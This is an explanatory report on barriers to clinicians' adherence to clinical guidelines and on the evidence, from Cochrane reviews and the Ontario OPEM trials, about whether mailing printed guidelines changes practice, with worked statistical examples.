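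Other complaints are about the guidelines themselves. In *Determinants of successful guideline implementation*, a national survey in China, more than two-thirds of practitioners said they used guidelines frequently. The main barriers they reported were a lack of training, recommendations that were too simple or too broad, and guidelines that disagreed with each other on the same topic. A guideline's sponsor could fix the last two problems without changing anything in a clinic.

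Later research appears to support Cabana's seven types of barriers. *Determinants of clinical practice guidelines' utilization for the management of musculoskeletal disorders*, a review of guidelines for muscle and joint problems, found barriers that agree with the 1999 list. Some of this agreement may be circular, because researchers who ask about seven barriers are likely to find those seven. *A scoping review of theories used to investigate clinician adherence* describes studies that based their interview guides or questionnaires on Cabana's categories.

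### Keeping doctors aware of new guidelines

Lack of awareness can be the easiest barrier to remove when a single recommendation is well publicized. Nearly all physicians in Pathman's survey had heard that infants should receive the hepatitis B vaccine. But it is harder to keep doctors informed of everything relevant, year after year. NICE alone published 48 new guidelines in 2023 and updated 28 others, or about three every two weeks, and a general practitioner may see patients with almost any of the conditions they cover.

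In *How are generalist doctors made aware, on an ongoing basis*, Leong, Kallis and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to keep these doctors informed. They found 10,301 papers in a database search and another 68 in reference lists. Only 14 papers met their criteria, and the reviewers found no clear evidence that any method worked.

Only three of the 14 papers dealt with new guidelines from several sources. One described Chinese clinicians who shared guidelines through the messaging service WeChat. Another evaluated weekly webinars on COVID-19 by asking participants what they had learned. The third tested alerts on handheld computers, and 8 of 16 respondents found the alerts at least somewhat useful. One of the other 11 papers described a study of 34 trainee family doctors who received printed guidelines. Afterwards, they felt more familiar with the guidelines but did no better on a test of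 their recommendations.

The review found no research on whether emailing guideline updates works, although every doctor in the English health service could have received them that way since 2004 and NICE offers email alerts. Its findings mostly reflect a lack of evidence, and a well-run alert service might do better than the studies suggest. The review also excluded campaigns for a single guideline, so it doesn't contradict the vaccine results.

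Leong and colleagues argue that a doctor who doesn't know that a guideline has changed has no reason to look it up. They describe awareness as a potentially rate-limiting step, meaning one that limits how fast the whole process can go. But in the studies of cesareans and vaccines, most of the doctors who didn't follow the recommendations already knew about them. Both could be right, because researchers probably prefer to study prominent recommendations, and awareness of an ordinary guideline update may be much lower.

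### There isn't enough time to follow them all

Even if an alert service made every family doctor aware of every recommendation, they might not have time to follow them all. *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care* (Porter, Boyd and colleagues, 2022) estimated how long this would take an American doctor. The study used a national health survey to simulate 1,000 practices of 2,500 patients each. For each patient, it calculated which preventive services and chronic disease visits the guidelines called for, how often, and how many minutes each would take. It then added time for acute illness and paperwork.

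The total was 26.7 hours per working day. Prevention took 14.1 hours, chronic disease 7.2, acute care 2.2, and documentation and messages 3.2. In *Family Physicians as Team Leaders* (2009), Yarnall, Østbye and colleagues had estimated 21.7 hours.

Counselling accounts for about 12 of the 26.7 hours, and advice on obesity alone for 4.1. Trials have found that obesity counselling works only when it is intensive (12 or more sessions a year), so Porter and colleagues allowed 72 minutes a year for each eligible patient. A doctor who skipped all counselling would still need almost 15 hours a day. Arranging breast cancer screening takes only about a minute a day. This fits the older surveys in Cabana's review, in which lack of time was a common complaint, but not about mammogram referrals.

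The estimate is partly guesswork, because the researchers had little data on how long a visit for a chronic disease takes and assumed 10 minutes for each disease. If nurses, dieticians and counsellors took over everything they could, the doctor's share would fall to 9.3 hours a day, and the rest of the team would take on 17.4 hours. Under the most favourable assumptions, which include a full team and only 1,500 patients, the doctor's share would fall to 4.5 hours. But a doctor working alone would need 16 hours a day even with 1,500 patients, so for her the conclusion doesn't depend much on the details.

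Physicians report a shortage of time. *Clinicians' time in different aspects of hypertension care* (Pikkemaat, de Pinho and colleagues, 2026) analysed survey answers from 357 physicians, mostly in Europe. For every activity, from measuring blood pressure to advising on lifestyle, they reported spending less time than they thought guideline-based care required.

Johansson, Guyatt and Montori (2023), in *Guidelines should consider clinicians’ time needed to treat*, want the panels that write guidelines to estimate this cost before they recommend anything. A trial protocol, *Health dialogue intervention versus opportunistic screening in primary care*, sets out three ways to express the time needed to treat. If $t$ is the clinician time per patient, $N$ the number of eligible patients, $T$ the total clinician time available for patient care, and $NNT$ the number of patients a clinician must treat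 for one to benefit, they are

$$\text{time per person helped} = NNT \times t, \qquad \text{absolute time} = N \times t, \qquad \text{relative time} = \frac{N \times t}{T}$$

If the advice to smokers raises the quit rate from 3% to 5%, a doctor must counsel 50 smokers to gain one extra quitter. At an assumed 10 minutes each, that takes a little over eight hours. If 400 of her patients smoke and she has 1,500 hours a year for patient care, counselling all of them once a year would take about 67 hours, or 4.4% of her time. A panel might well think this worthwhile, but she wouldn't have time to follow many recommendations of that size.

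Guideline panels have made a great many recommendations. *Prioritizing Patients With the Greatest Care Needs* (Niklasson, Montori and Johansson, 2025) reports that NICE recommends 379 lifestyle interventions, almost 100 of which apply to more than a quarter of the population. Following them all would take more doctors than the United Kingdom has and five times its number of nurses. Only 3% of the interventions are supported by evidence of high or moderate certainty that they help people change their behaviour.

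A panel can publish the hours each recommendation requires and still keep the ones clinics can't afford, so that the public learns what care it is missing. One could object that panels should say what good care is and leave staffing to governments, but a government that wanted to hire enough staff would need to know the hours too. Without that number, each doctor has to decide alone which recommendations to neglect.

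### Doctors rely on each other more than on documents

Doctors might not open a guideline even when they have plenty of time. For *Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed "mindlines?"*, Gabbay and le May (2004) spent two years on and off observing the staff of "Lawndale", their name for a respected general practice in the south of England. They sat in on consultations, home visits and meetings, joined coffee-room conversations, and asked clinicians why they had acted as they did. They then checked their findings at a very different practice in a northern city.

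In all that time the researchers never saw a clinician follow the steps that advocates of evidence-based medicine recommend, which are to frame a question, look up the research and appraise it. Nor did clinicians read guidelines during consultations, except to point at one on the wall while explaining something. One partner said that if a guideline that came in the post looked authoritative, he leafed through it to make sure nothing major in his practice needed to change. If something did, he discussed it with his colleagues before deciding what to do.

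The researchers coined the word "mindlines" for the internal, mostly unspoken guides that clinicians used instead of written guidelines. Clinicians build a mindline for a kind of case from their training, their experience, a little reading and, above all, talking with colleagues they trust. They adjust it when they hear that a respected colleague does things differently.

Lawndale's policy on statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, is an example. At first, each partner decided whom to treat, and they compared their decisions in informal chats. One partner then led an audit, the group argued about the results at a meeting, and someone agreed to read up on the details and report back. Published evidence could enter this process through the partner who did the reading. The others tended to trust whoever had the expertise and didn't ask where the information came from.

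A mailed guideline may therefore affect doctors who never read it, if it convinces a colleague they listen to. For the same reason, a doctor who reads it may not change her practice until her colleagues have discussed it. A survey that asks individual physicians whether they know a guideline would not detect either effect.

Mindlines can also spread bad practice. *10 years of mindlines* (Wieringa and Greenhalgh, 2015) describes a study of why clinicians in Tanzania overdiagnosed malaria. The clinicians shared the conviction that malaria was easier to diagnose than the alternatives, more acceptable as a diagnosis, and indefensible to miss. They had picked up these beliefs during training and kept them throughout their careers, despite national guidelines.

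Gabbay and le May studied two practices but observed mainly one. They chose both for their good reputation, and knew of others whose doctors used online information more or hardly talked to each other. They also did their fieldwork more than 20 years ago, when looking something up during a consultation was slower. The idea of mindlines has since become popular, but the number of citations is a poor guide to how many researchers have tested it. Wieringa and Greenhalgh found 340 publications that mentioned mindlines or cited the original paper, and confirmed that 195 of them never used the word.

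### How much non-adherence is justified?

A doctor who skips the annual foot check may have forgotten it, or the patient may have lost both feet. Shehu and colleagues don't count departing from a guideline for a good reason as non-adherence. Most adherence statistics count both cases as non-adherence, because they measure only whether the patient received the care.

Doctors often say they have good reasons for not following guidelines. In the eczema survey, an average of 29.5% of general practitioners agreed that a recommendation didn't apply to some groups of patients, and 31.5% cited patients' preferences. Among the German diabetes physicians, 54% said patients' refusal was often a reason for not following guidelines, although they rated medical reasons as one of the lesser barriers.

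For patients with several diseases, following each guideline in turn may be the wrong approach. *Is ‘too much medicine’ a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, by a working group of the Guidelines International Network, argues that doctor and patient should use their time to decide together which problems come first. Niklasson and colleagues give the example of a 74-year-old woman with raised blood sugar, high cholesterol and knee pain, who can't sleep after her son's suicide. A doctor who spends the visit on her cholesterol drugs, her drinking questionnaire and her exercise would score well on guideline adherence but would be caring for her badly.

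A doctor's reason for not following a guideline isn't necessarily a good one. The doctors who ordered many back X-rays sincerely believed that reassurance justified the test. A doctor may cite a patient's refusal when the patient refused because the doctor explained the treatment halfheartedly. Questionnaires can't show which reasons are good. Finding out would require doctors to record their reason at the time of each departure, and other clinicians to judge it against the patient's record.

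Suppose such a review covered 100 eligible patients. Sixty received the recommended care, and the reviewers accepted the doctor's reason for not giving it in 15 of the other 40 cases. If all 60 treated patients should have been treated, the highest adherence compatible with good care would be 85%, and 71% of the 85 patients who should have received the care did. These numbers are invented, and the share of justified exceptions surely differs between recommendations. It should be small for ordering a routine blood test and large for starting a drug with serious side effects in frail patients.

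This makes 100% adherence a poor target for most recommendations. A doctor could reach it only by overriding some patients' wishes or giving some patients a treatment that would harm them, and she would have to take the time from other work. Niklasson and colleagues object to performance measures because rewarding easily counted services draws doctors towards healthy people and away from those with greater needs. In the letter *Guidelines and clinicians’ time needed to treat*, Marlowe (2023), a London general practitioner, asks managers to stop using guidelines to judge performance at all.

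Managers could let doctors exclude patients from measurement for a stated reason, and check a sample of the exclusions. Giving up measurement would go too far, because it would also protect doctors who simply forgot.

The ceiling also affects how to judge attempts to raise adherence. A mailing that raises adherence from 60% to 64% closes 10% of the gap to 100%, but if the real ceiling is 85%, it closes 16% of the gap worth closing.

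## How much does sending out guidelines change practice on average?

Reviewers now think that mailing guidelines to doctors raises adherence by about 4 percentage points on average, for example from 60% to 64%. In the 1990s, they concluded that mailings did little or nothing. A 2004 review put the gain at about 8 points, and three later reviews put it at 4, 2 and 4. These differences probably come more from the reviewers' methods than from changes in how doctors responded to mailings. The reviewers changed which trials they included and, more importantly, how they combined them.

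### The verdict of the 1990s

Freemantle, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *WITHDRAWN: Printed educational materials*, reviewed the early studies for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health research. Cochrane has since withdrawn this review and published newer ones on the same question. The reviewers found 11 studies covering more than 1,848 physicians, and nine of the studies compared printed materials with no intervention. Estimates of the benefit for practice ranged from -3% to 243.4%. These must be relative changes, because adherence can't rise by 243 percentage points. The studies reported their results too poorly to combine, and the reviewers called the effects "small and of uncertain clinical significance".

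Seven years later, Grimshaw, Thomas and colleagues (2004), in *Effectiveness and efficiency of guideline dissemination and implementation strategies*, explained how Freemantle and colleagues had reached this view. They had counted how many studies found a statistically significant benefit, a method called vote counting. They had also excluded studies with a "unit of analysis error", in which researchers randomly assign whole practices but analyse the patients as if each were independent. None of the remaining comparisons showed a significant improvement in practice.

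In a trial with a design effect of 3.45, like the example with 50 patients per practice, this error makes the standard error look 1.86 times too small, so a reported p-value of 0.05 should be about 0.29. Grimshaw and colleagues found potential errors of this kind in 53% of the cluster randomized trials they reviewed. The error distorts only the significance test and the confidence interval. It is unlikely to bias the estimated size of the effect, so reviewers who discard these trials also discard usable estimates.

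Other researchers then wrote overviews, which are reviews of reviews. Bero and colleagues published one in the *BMJ* in 1998 that compared what systematic reviews had found about different ways of changing practice. It is the most cited of the overviews covered by *Exploring the evolution of evidence synthesis*. In 1999, the NHS Centre for Reviews and Dissemination concluded from an overview of 44 reviews that passive dissemination is "generally ineffective" on its own, though it may raise awareness. Flaws in the methods of source reviews carry over into an overview, and Grimshaw and colleagues objected that many of the reviews behind such conclusions had counted votes and ignored unit of analysis errors.

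### The same trials can give opposite answers

Suppose six trials of mailed guidelines find gains of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 percentage points, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±8.1 points, as in the earlier example of a trial with 40 practices. Every interval includes zero, so a reviewer who counts significant results would report that none of the trials found an effect. A reviewer who takes the median would report a gain of 4.5 points.

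Counting significant results gives the wrong answer here because each trial was too small. If the true gain were 4 points, a trial of this size would have only about a one-in-six chance of a significant result. The six results average 4.5 points, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8, which excludes zero. All six trials favoured the mailing, which would happen only once in 64 tries if mailings did nothing. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, McKenzie and Brennan (2019) call vote counting based on significance "unacceptable".

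The median has a different weakness, which is that it gives every trial the same influence. Suppose a seventh trial, far larger than the others, finds a difference of zero with a confidence interval of ±1 point. The table compares three ways of summarizing the trials. The last row weights each trial by its precision, as a standard meta-analysis does.

| Summary | Six small trials | With the large trial added |
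|---|---|---|
| Significant results | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 |
| Median gain | 4.5 points | 4 points |
| Weighted average gain (95% confidence interval) | 4.5 points (1.2 to 7.8) | 0.4 points (-0.6 to 1.3) |

Including the large trial barely changes the median effect but reduces the weighted average almost to zero. Most of the disagreements between reviews since 2004 resemble one of the differences in this table.

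### What the 2004 review found

Jeremy Grimshaw, a health services researcher, had also worked on the Freemantle review. For the new review, he and his colleagues screened more than 150,000 search results and included 235 studies published up to mid-1998, which made 309 comparisons. Adherence improved in 86.6% of the comparisons that measured it as a yes-or-no outcome. *Is evidence-based implementation of evidence-based care possible?* (Grimshaw and Eccles, 2004), a short account of the same work, reports a median improvement of about 10 percentage points across all methods.

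Only 18 of the 309 comparisons tested educational materials alone against no intervention, and only four of these were cluster randomized trials that reported adherence as a percentage. All four found improvements, ranging from 3.6 to 17 percentage points with a median of 8.1. Two had potential unit of analysis errors, and the reviewers couldn't determine whether the third trial's result was statistically significant. The fourth found a 6-point gain that wasn't statistically significant.

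These figures imply that the four results were about 3.6, 6, 10.2 and 17. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so if one of them is 6, the other must be 10.2. Removing the highest result would lower the median to 6, and removing the lowest would raise it to 10.2. A fifth trial, which randomly assigned individual patients, found that care got worse by 8.3 points. Including it would also have lowered the median to 6.

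The interrupted time series were no more consistent. Of the six that Grimshaw and colleagues reanalysed, two showed a significant jump in adherence after the materials went out, but in both the trend then worsened, which suggests the effect wore off. Another showed a significant deterioration. The reviewers concluded that materials may have a modest and perhaps short-lived effect, and that the evidence was sparse and poor.

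They acknowledged that the Freemantle team's method would have led them to a similar conclusion. They didn't claim to have proved that printed materials work, but they advised policy makers not to dismiss an approach that might help, costs little and is easy to carry out.

### Why a mailing can look better than a visit

The 2004 review also covered active implementation. The table gives its results from cluster randomized trials.

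| Method | Comparisons | Median gain in points | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 14 | 14.1 | -1.0 to 34.0 |
| Educational materials | 4 | 8.1 | 3.6 to 17 |
| Audit and feedback | 5 | 7.0 | 1.3 to 16.0 |
| Packages that include educational outreach | 13 | 6.0 | -4 to 17.4 |

Grimshaw and colleagues warn against using this table to rank the methods, because few of the trials compared two methods directly. Researchers tend to choose the method they expect to work for their problem, so trials of different methods also differ in the behaviour they target and the obstacles to changing it. The table therefore doesn't justify a health manager's decision to stop paying for outreach visits, even though mailed materials appear to have a larger effect.

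Half of the 38 studies of reminders alone were about preventive services, compared with three of the 18 studies of educational materials. Doctors may often miss a preventive service because they forget it during an appointment about something else, and a reminder solves that problem. Educational outreach visits may look weak partly because researchers used them for habits that were harder to change.

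A trial's design can affect the measured gain as much as the intervention does. For interventions directed at patients, the median gain was 20.8 points in three comparisons that randomly assigned clusters and 1.0 point in three that randomly assigned individual patients. Assigning individual patients can hide an effect, because the same doctor may treat patients in both groups. But all three cluster comparisons had potential unit of analysis errors, so the 20.8-point figure isn't reliable either.

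In their review, Grimshaw and colleagues found no relationship between the number of methods in a package and its effect. This contradicted another common belief of the 1990s, that combining several methods works better than using one. Adding educational materials to other methods didn't seem to help.

### Three Cochrane estimates: 4, 2 and 4

Cochrane replaced the Freemantle review with a new series that reports medians. *Printed educational materials* (2008) included 23 studies, and the median gain in adherence across six trials was 4.3 points. For the 2012 update, the reviewers searched every database again from its start, this time for printed rather than published material. They found 45 studies, and the median gain fell to 2 points. *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* (2020) included 84 studies and reported a median gain of 4 points.

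| Year of review | Studies included | Trials behind the median | Median gain in points | Spread of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 18 on materials alone | 4 | 8.1 | 3.6 to 17 (all) |
| 2008 | 23 | 6 | 4.3 | -8.0 to 9.6 (all) |
| 2012 | 45 | 7 | 2 | 0 to 11 (all) |
| 2020 | 84 | not given | 4 | 1 to 9 (middle half) |

The trials behind these medians are too few for the changes to mean much. Let $M$ be the true median of all the trials that researchers might run. Each trial has an even chance of landing above or below $M$, so $M$ lies outside the observed range only if all $n$ trials land on the same side of it. Therefore

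$$P(\text{lowest result} < M < \text{highest result}) = 1 - 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

For the six trials of 2008, there is a 96.9% chance that the true median lies between -8.0 and 9.6 points. For the seven trials of 2012, there is a 98.4% chance that it lies between 0 and 11 points, so the data fit almost any true median in that range. The median's fall from 4.3 to 2 and its return to 4 could easily be chance. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the trials are an unbiased random sample.

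Descriptions of these estimates have also been inconsistent. SUPPORT Summaries, a series that condenses systematic reviews for policy makers, has covered the question twice, and it used more favourable wording when the estimate was smaller. *Do printed educational materials have any effect on professional practice* (2009) stated that materials "may lead to little or no difference" in practice, when the latest estimate was 4.3 points. *What are the effects of printed educational materials on professional practice* (2016), based on the 2012 review, stated that materials "may slightly improve practice", when the estimate was 2 points.

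### The 2020 review in detail

Of the 84 studies in the 2020 review, 32 were randomized trials, 50 were interrupted time series and two were controlled before-and-after studies. All but two compared materials with no intervention. When a study measured several outcomes, the reviewers took the median effect within that study, and then took the median across studies.

The main result comes from trials that randomly assigned 3,963 healthcare professionals in 3,073 units, such as practices. The median absolute difference was 4 percentage points, with an interquartile range of 1 to 9 points. Cochrane's reviewers had moderate certainty in this evidence, so they wrote that materials "probably" improve practice. The 2012 estimate had low certainty.

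Other measures of practice neither confirm nor contradict this result. Some trials measured counts, such as the number of prescriptions, instead of a share of patients. Their median effect was 0.11 standard deviations in favour of the materials, but the middle half of the effects ranged from -0.16 to 0.52. This evidence was of very low certainty, as was the evidence from the time series. Researchers had conducted most of the time series after the event, without stating in advance what effect they expected or allowing for an existing trend. Half of the randomized trials were at risk of selection bias, meaning the groups may have differed from the start.

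The median difference in patients' health was 2 percentage points (interquartile range -0.5 to 9), and the reviewers judged that materials probably make little or no difference to it. The 2008 review found a median of -4.3 points for patient outcomes such as returning to work or quitting smoking, but that apparent harm was probably due to chance, since the figure came from only three studies.

Even a mailing that changes what doctors do should have little measurable effect on patients' health. If a drug prevents a heart attack in one of every 20 patients who take it, and a mailing gets the drug to four more of every 100 eligible patients, the mailing prevents one heart attack per 500 eligible patients. Few trials could detect an effect that small, so a trial that finds no improvement in health is weak evidence that doctors ignored the guideline.

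Two studies compared paper with a computerized version of the same material. In the randomized trial, with 139 professionals, adherence was 2 points lower with the computerized version (interquartile range -3 to 0). In the other study, with 32 professionals, adherence tended to be higher with the computerized version, but the evidence was very uncertain. Moving a document from paper to a screen probably matters little, though two small studies can't settle the question. Neither tested software that applies a recommendation to a particular patient, which would count as active implementation.

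The reviewers wanted to learn which materials work best, so they classified each one by its source, delivery channel, content and format. They couldn't tell which of these characteristics influenced the effect, and the reviewers in 2008 and 2012 couldn't either. Someone designing a guideline may have good reasons to shorten it or put a respected name on it, but these reviews don't show how much either change would increase adherence.

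In July 2026, Cochrane's website still showed the 2020 version of the review, and the search for that version ended in February 2019. The standard estimate therefore leaves out more than seven years of newer studies.

### Why a review of family doctors found no benefit

Grudniewicz, Kealy and colleagues (2015) reached a much more negative conclusion in *What is the effectiveness of printed educational materials on primary care physician*, published between the last two Cochrane updates. They included only materials meant for primary care physicians. They selected 40 studies, 37 of them randomized trials, and combined 26 in eight meta-analyses. None of the eight found a significant effect, and the reviewers concluded that printed materials don't improve physicians' behaviour, their knowledge or their patients' outcomes.

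For several of the meta-analyses, this conclusion is too strong. Five of the eight had three or fewer studies. Another combined four trials, with 531 physicians, that measured behaviour on a continuous scale. Its average effect was 0.35 standard deviations, well above the 0.13 in the 2012 Cochrane review, but the confidence interval ran from -0.06 to 0.76. For knowledge measured on a continuous scale, the estimate was 0.65, with an interval from -0.21 to 1.51. Both results are compatible with no effect and with a large one. Grudniewicz and colleagues say their analyses may have had too few outcomes to detect small differences.

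The largest analysis, which is harder to dismiss, combined nine studies covering 3,273,788 patients and measured whether each patient received the recommended care. Patients whose doctors got the materials were 0.99 times as likely to receive it as other patients, with a confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.01. If 60% of patients received the recommended care without the materials, the upper limit corresponds to 60.6% with them, which is too low for an average gain of 4 points.

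Grudniewicz and colleagues suggest that the small gain in the 2012 Cochrane review came from materials aimed at specialists. This is possible, since only 11 of their 40 studies were also in that review. But according to SUPPORT Summaries, most of the trials behind the Cochrane estimate took place in general practice. Grudniewicz and colleagues also suspect that the Cochrane review inflated the effect by using several outcomes per study. They used one, chosen at random if a study had no single primary outcome. It isn't clear why the median of a study's outcomes should usually be higher than one picked at random.

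Weighting is a more convincing explanation. A meta-analysis gives large trials more influence, as in the last row of the invented example. The analysis of patient outcomes is an extreme case. It covered 935,252 patients in five trials, and all but 1,463 of them were in *Effect of an Educational Toolkit on Quality of Care*, one of the large Ontario trials. That trial received 100% of the weight, whereas a median would have given it no more weight than a trial with eight doctors. The combined result was exactly no effect. Without that trial, the estimate was a 9% relative improvement, with an interval from a 9% deterioration to a 29% improvement.

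The gain in a typical trial of printed materials is a few points, but the average gain across all patients in such trials is close to zero. Neither figure is clearly the better summary. Small trials may overstate the gain, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results and because doctors who volunteer for a study may be unusually willing to change. Large trials are more precise, but there are few of them, and a precise result for one diabetes toolkit is weak evidence about a guideline on X-rays. The true average is probably above zero but below 4 points.

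Another 14 studies didn't fit into the meta-analyses, so Grudniewicz and colleagues counted how many of their outcomes improved significantly. They found that 14 of 71 did and stress that the large majority did not, but if the materials never worked, chance should produce only about two significant improvements. The successes were concentrated in a few studies. Guidelines on chest X-rays improved all four outcomes measured in one study, while five other studies found no improvement in any measure of doctors' behaviour. This pattern fits a method that sometimes works well and often doesn't work at all, although outcomes from the same study tend to rise and fall together, which could explain some of the clustering.

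Later overviews repeat the conclusions of whichever reviews they include. *Promoting professional behaviour change in healthcare* (2015) lists six reviews devoted to educational materials, of which four found benefits for practice and two found no clear benefit in primary care. *‘It depends’*, an overview of 86 reviews, relies on Grudniewicz and colleagues for printed materials and reports that these materials were not effective. It does not report the Cochrane reviewers' conclusion that such materials probably help.

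### What 4 points means for a particular guideline

An improvement of four percentage points can be worthwhile. In a population the size of Holman's, with about 1.6 million people with diabetes, it would mean 64,000 more people getting a foot check. Grimshaw and Eccles also argue that modest gains can matter across a whole population even if no single practice notices them.

The median is a poor forecast of any one guideline's effect. The interquartile range suggests that a new mailing has about a one-in-four chance of raising adherence by 9 points or more, and the same chance of raising it by 1 point or less. Some of that spread is noise. If every mailing truly raised adherence by 4 points, and every trial had a confidence interval of ±8.1 points, the middle half of the results would run from about 1.2 to 6.8. The observed range of 1 to 9 is only somewhat wider, so we can't tell from it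 how much guidelines really differ in their effects.

Only 16 of the 45 studies in the 2012 review tested evidence-based guidelines. Another 23 tested journal publications, and the rest tested newsletters, summaries or reprints. Taking the median outcome in each study also hides uneven results. If one of a guideline's nine recommendations gains 30 points and the other eight gain nothing, the median gain is zero.

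A trial can underestimate the combined effect of publishing and mailing a guideline, because doctors who aren't mailed it may still read about it in a journal or hear about it from a colleague. The trial then measures only what mailing adds to publication. Short trials may also overstate the lasting effect. The trials behind the 2012 estimate followed practice for six months on average, and if the effect fades, as it seemed to in two of the time series from 2004, the gain after several years would be smaller.

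An average gain of 4 points could come from a minority of doctors. If a third of doctors read the guideline and their adherence rises by 12 points, while the others throw it away, the average gain is 4 points. The sponsor would then want to know how to get more doctors to read it, although those who already do may be the most willing to change. Few trials can help with this, because only nine of the 40 studies that Grudniewicz and colleagues reviewed measured things like whether doctors had received or read the material.

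## Why did the large Ontario trials find no effect?

The 8-point gain in the 2004 review made mailings look cost-effective, and it prompted a team in Ontario, led by the health researcher Merrick Zwarenstein, to test them on a much larger scale. Earlier trials had mostly been small, and some had analysed their data incorrectly. The team wanted trials that would reliably detect a gain of 5 percentage points. It ran three in 2005, each covering more than 4,500 family doctors, and none found an effect. Another Ontario trial tested a more elaborate mailing in 2009 and also found no benefit.

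### Three messages in one newsletter

In *The Ontario printed educational message (OPEM) trial to narrow the evidence-practice gap*, Zwarenstein, Hux and colleagues (2007) say they looked for message topics among common conditions in which care fell far short of guidelines and the province's records would show any change. They also wanted topics on which doctors faced no structural or financial obstacle to following the advice. This gave the messages a fair chance of working, because a message could fix the problem if doctors lacked only information.

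They settled on three recommendations: that doctors treat blood pressure and cholesterol more aggressively in people with diabetes, refer more of these patients for retinal screening, and start more patients with high blood pressure on thiazides. Thiazides are cheap diuretics that work at least as well as the newer drugs many doctors preferred.

The messages went out with *informed*, a free newsletter that a Toronto research institute mailed to nearly 15,000 health care providers. One version was a postcard-sized card with brief instructions, stapled to the front page. The other was a two-page article in the same style as the rest of the issue, with more background, a summary of the guideline and references. For each topic, the team randomly assigned practices to receive the newsletter with the card, the article, both or neither. The team put doctors who shared an address in the same group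 so that they wouldn't pass the message to colleagues in the control group.

| Outcome | Newsletter only | With article | With card | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes who got a new blood pressure or cholesterol drug, or a higher dose | 46.4% | 45.5% | 46.0% | 46.2% |
| People with diabetes who had an eye examination within 90 days of seeing the doctor | 31.6% | 31.3% | 32.8% | 32.3% |
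| Newly treated patients with high blood pressure who started on a thiazide alone | 27.6% | 27.4% | 26.8% | 28.3% |

*Printed educational messages aimed at family practitioners fail to increase retinal screening* (Zwarenstein, Shiller and colleagues, 2014) reports the retinal trial, which analysed 5,048 physicians and 179,833 patients. The card and article explained that screening helps prevent vision loss and that the province pays for it. Some doctors also received a pad of slips to remind patients to book an examination, so their mailing was not purely passive dissemination. This mailing didn't help; among patients whose doctors got the card, the article and the pad, 31.2% had an examination, and the 95% confidence interval for the absolute difference ran from -1.3 to +1.1 percentage points. The card's small advantage in the table disappeared once the analysis allowed for clustering.

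That interval is narrow because the trial spread its patients over 4,181 practices, about 43 in each. The intracluster correlation was 0.024, so the design effect was about 1 + 42 × 0.024 = 2.0. The trial therefore provided as much information as about 90,000 independent patients, compared with 580 in the earlier 40-practice example.

The 31% figure covers only patients who hadn't had an eye examination in the previous nine months, so it isn't the screening rate for everyone with diabetes. Zwarenstein's team excluded the others, who made up two-thirds of the patients who visited these doctors. Canadian guidelines at the time called for screening people with type 2 diabetes every two years, so some of the remaining patients weren't due for an examination, and a doctor could reasonably have not suggested one. This would dilute any effect, but probably not enough to hide an effect of the usual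 size. If half of the patients weren't due, a 4-point gain among the other half would have appeared as a 2-point gain overall, and the confidence interval excludes that.

The thiazide trial's results are less precise. *Printed educational messages fail to increase use of thiazides as first-line medication* (Zwarenstein, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2016) analysed 4,504 physicians but only 23,508 patients, because few people start blood pressure treatment in any one year. Patients of the same doctor also tended to get the same drug, with an intracluster correlation of 0.18.

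This trial compared two cards, one written by the trial team in the usual way and the other by a separate group that included health psychologists, using a theory of what makes people act. The psychologists' card said doctors could "feel good" about giving patients the most effective treatment. It also included a question about whether they would routinely prescribe thiazides, with the answers printed as "YES" and "no". Neither card worked, although the trial can't firmly exclude an average-sized gain from combining the psychologists' card with the article. That combination had the least certain estimate, for which Zwarenstein and colleagues give a range of -1.5 to +3.5 percentage points. The upper limit of its odds ratio was 1.21, equivalent to a gain of almost 4 points from a starting rate of 27.6%.

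*Printed educational materials directed at Ontario family physicians do not improve adherence* (Howie, Klar and colleagues, 2021) reported the results for the diabetes drugs 16 years after the mailing. It covered 4,118 practices and 185,454 patients aged 66 and over. The odds ratio for more intensive treatment was 1.01 with the card (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.04) and 0.99 with the article (0.96 to 1.02). Since about 46% of patients in every group had their treatment intensified, the card could have added at most about 1 percentage point. Intensified treatment is a rough measure of adherence, because some patients were already taking everything the guidelines recommended.

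The administrative records showed clear differences between doctors, so the trials probably didn't miss an effect just because the records were too crude to reveal changes in what doctors do. In the thiazide trial, the odds that a patient started on a thiazide were 1.39 times as high with a rural doctor as with an urban one, and 1.27 times as high with a female doctor as with a male one.

### Most doctors already said they intended to refer

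A trial of this kind shows whether a message worked, but not why. Grimshaw, Zwarenstein and colleagues therefore planned to survey the doctors in the retinal and thiazide trials before and after each mailing (*Looking inside the black box*, 2007). They based the questions on the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological model also used to write the thiazide card.

According to this theory, whether people do something depends mainly on whether they intend to do it and whether they think they can. Their intention depends on whether they think the action is a good idea (attitude), whether they think other people expect it of them (subjective norm), and whether they think it is within their power (perceived behavioural control). The researchers expected a printed message to improve attitudes and norms, and so strengthen intentions, without affecting perceived control. They measured each element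 by asking doctors to rate statements on a scale from 1 to 7, such as that they "plan to" take the recommended action.

*Looking inside the black box* (2014) reported the results of the retinal survey. Two months before the mailing, doctors' mean intention to refer patients for screening was already 6.29 out of 7. Attitude averaged 6.18, subjective norm 6.07 and perceived control 6.04. Six months after the mailing, none of the four measures had changed significantly, whichever message the doctors had received.

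If these answers are accurate, the doctors didn't need the messages to persuade them. In Pathman's terms, they had already agreed with the recommendation and adopted it, and patients went unscreened because of later obstacles. In response to an open survey question, doctors said that they forgot to tell the patient, that the practice was too busy, or that they had to write a referral letter every year. They also said that patients lived far from a specialist, waited a long time for an appointment or didn't see the point of one. A card explaining why screening matters doesn't shorten the wait for an appointment. The answers also suggest that the trial team was wrong to think that referral faced no structural barriers.

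One doctor mentioned that patients sometimes stayed away because the province had stopped paying for most adults' eye examinations, although people with diabetes were still covered. Consistent with this, screening in the trial rose sharply at age 65, when everyone becomes entitled to a free examination, even though younger patients with diabetes were already entitled to one. Confusion about cost may therefore have kept some younger patients away, though older people also have other reasons to visit an optometrist. Zwarenstein and colleagues doubted that patients would ignore a doctor's recommendation just because they weren't yet 65. But a patient who expects a bill might well do so, and the coverage information on the card was for the doctor, not the patient.

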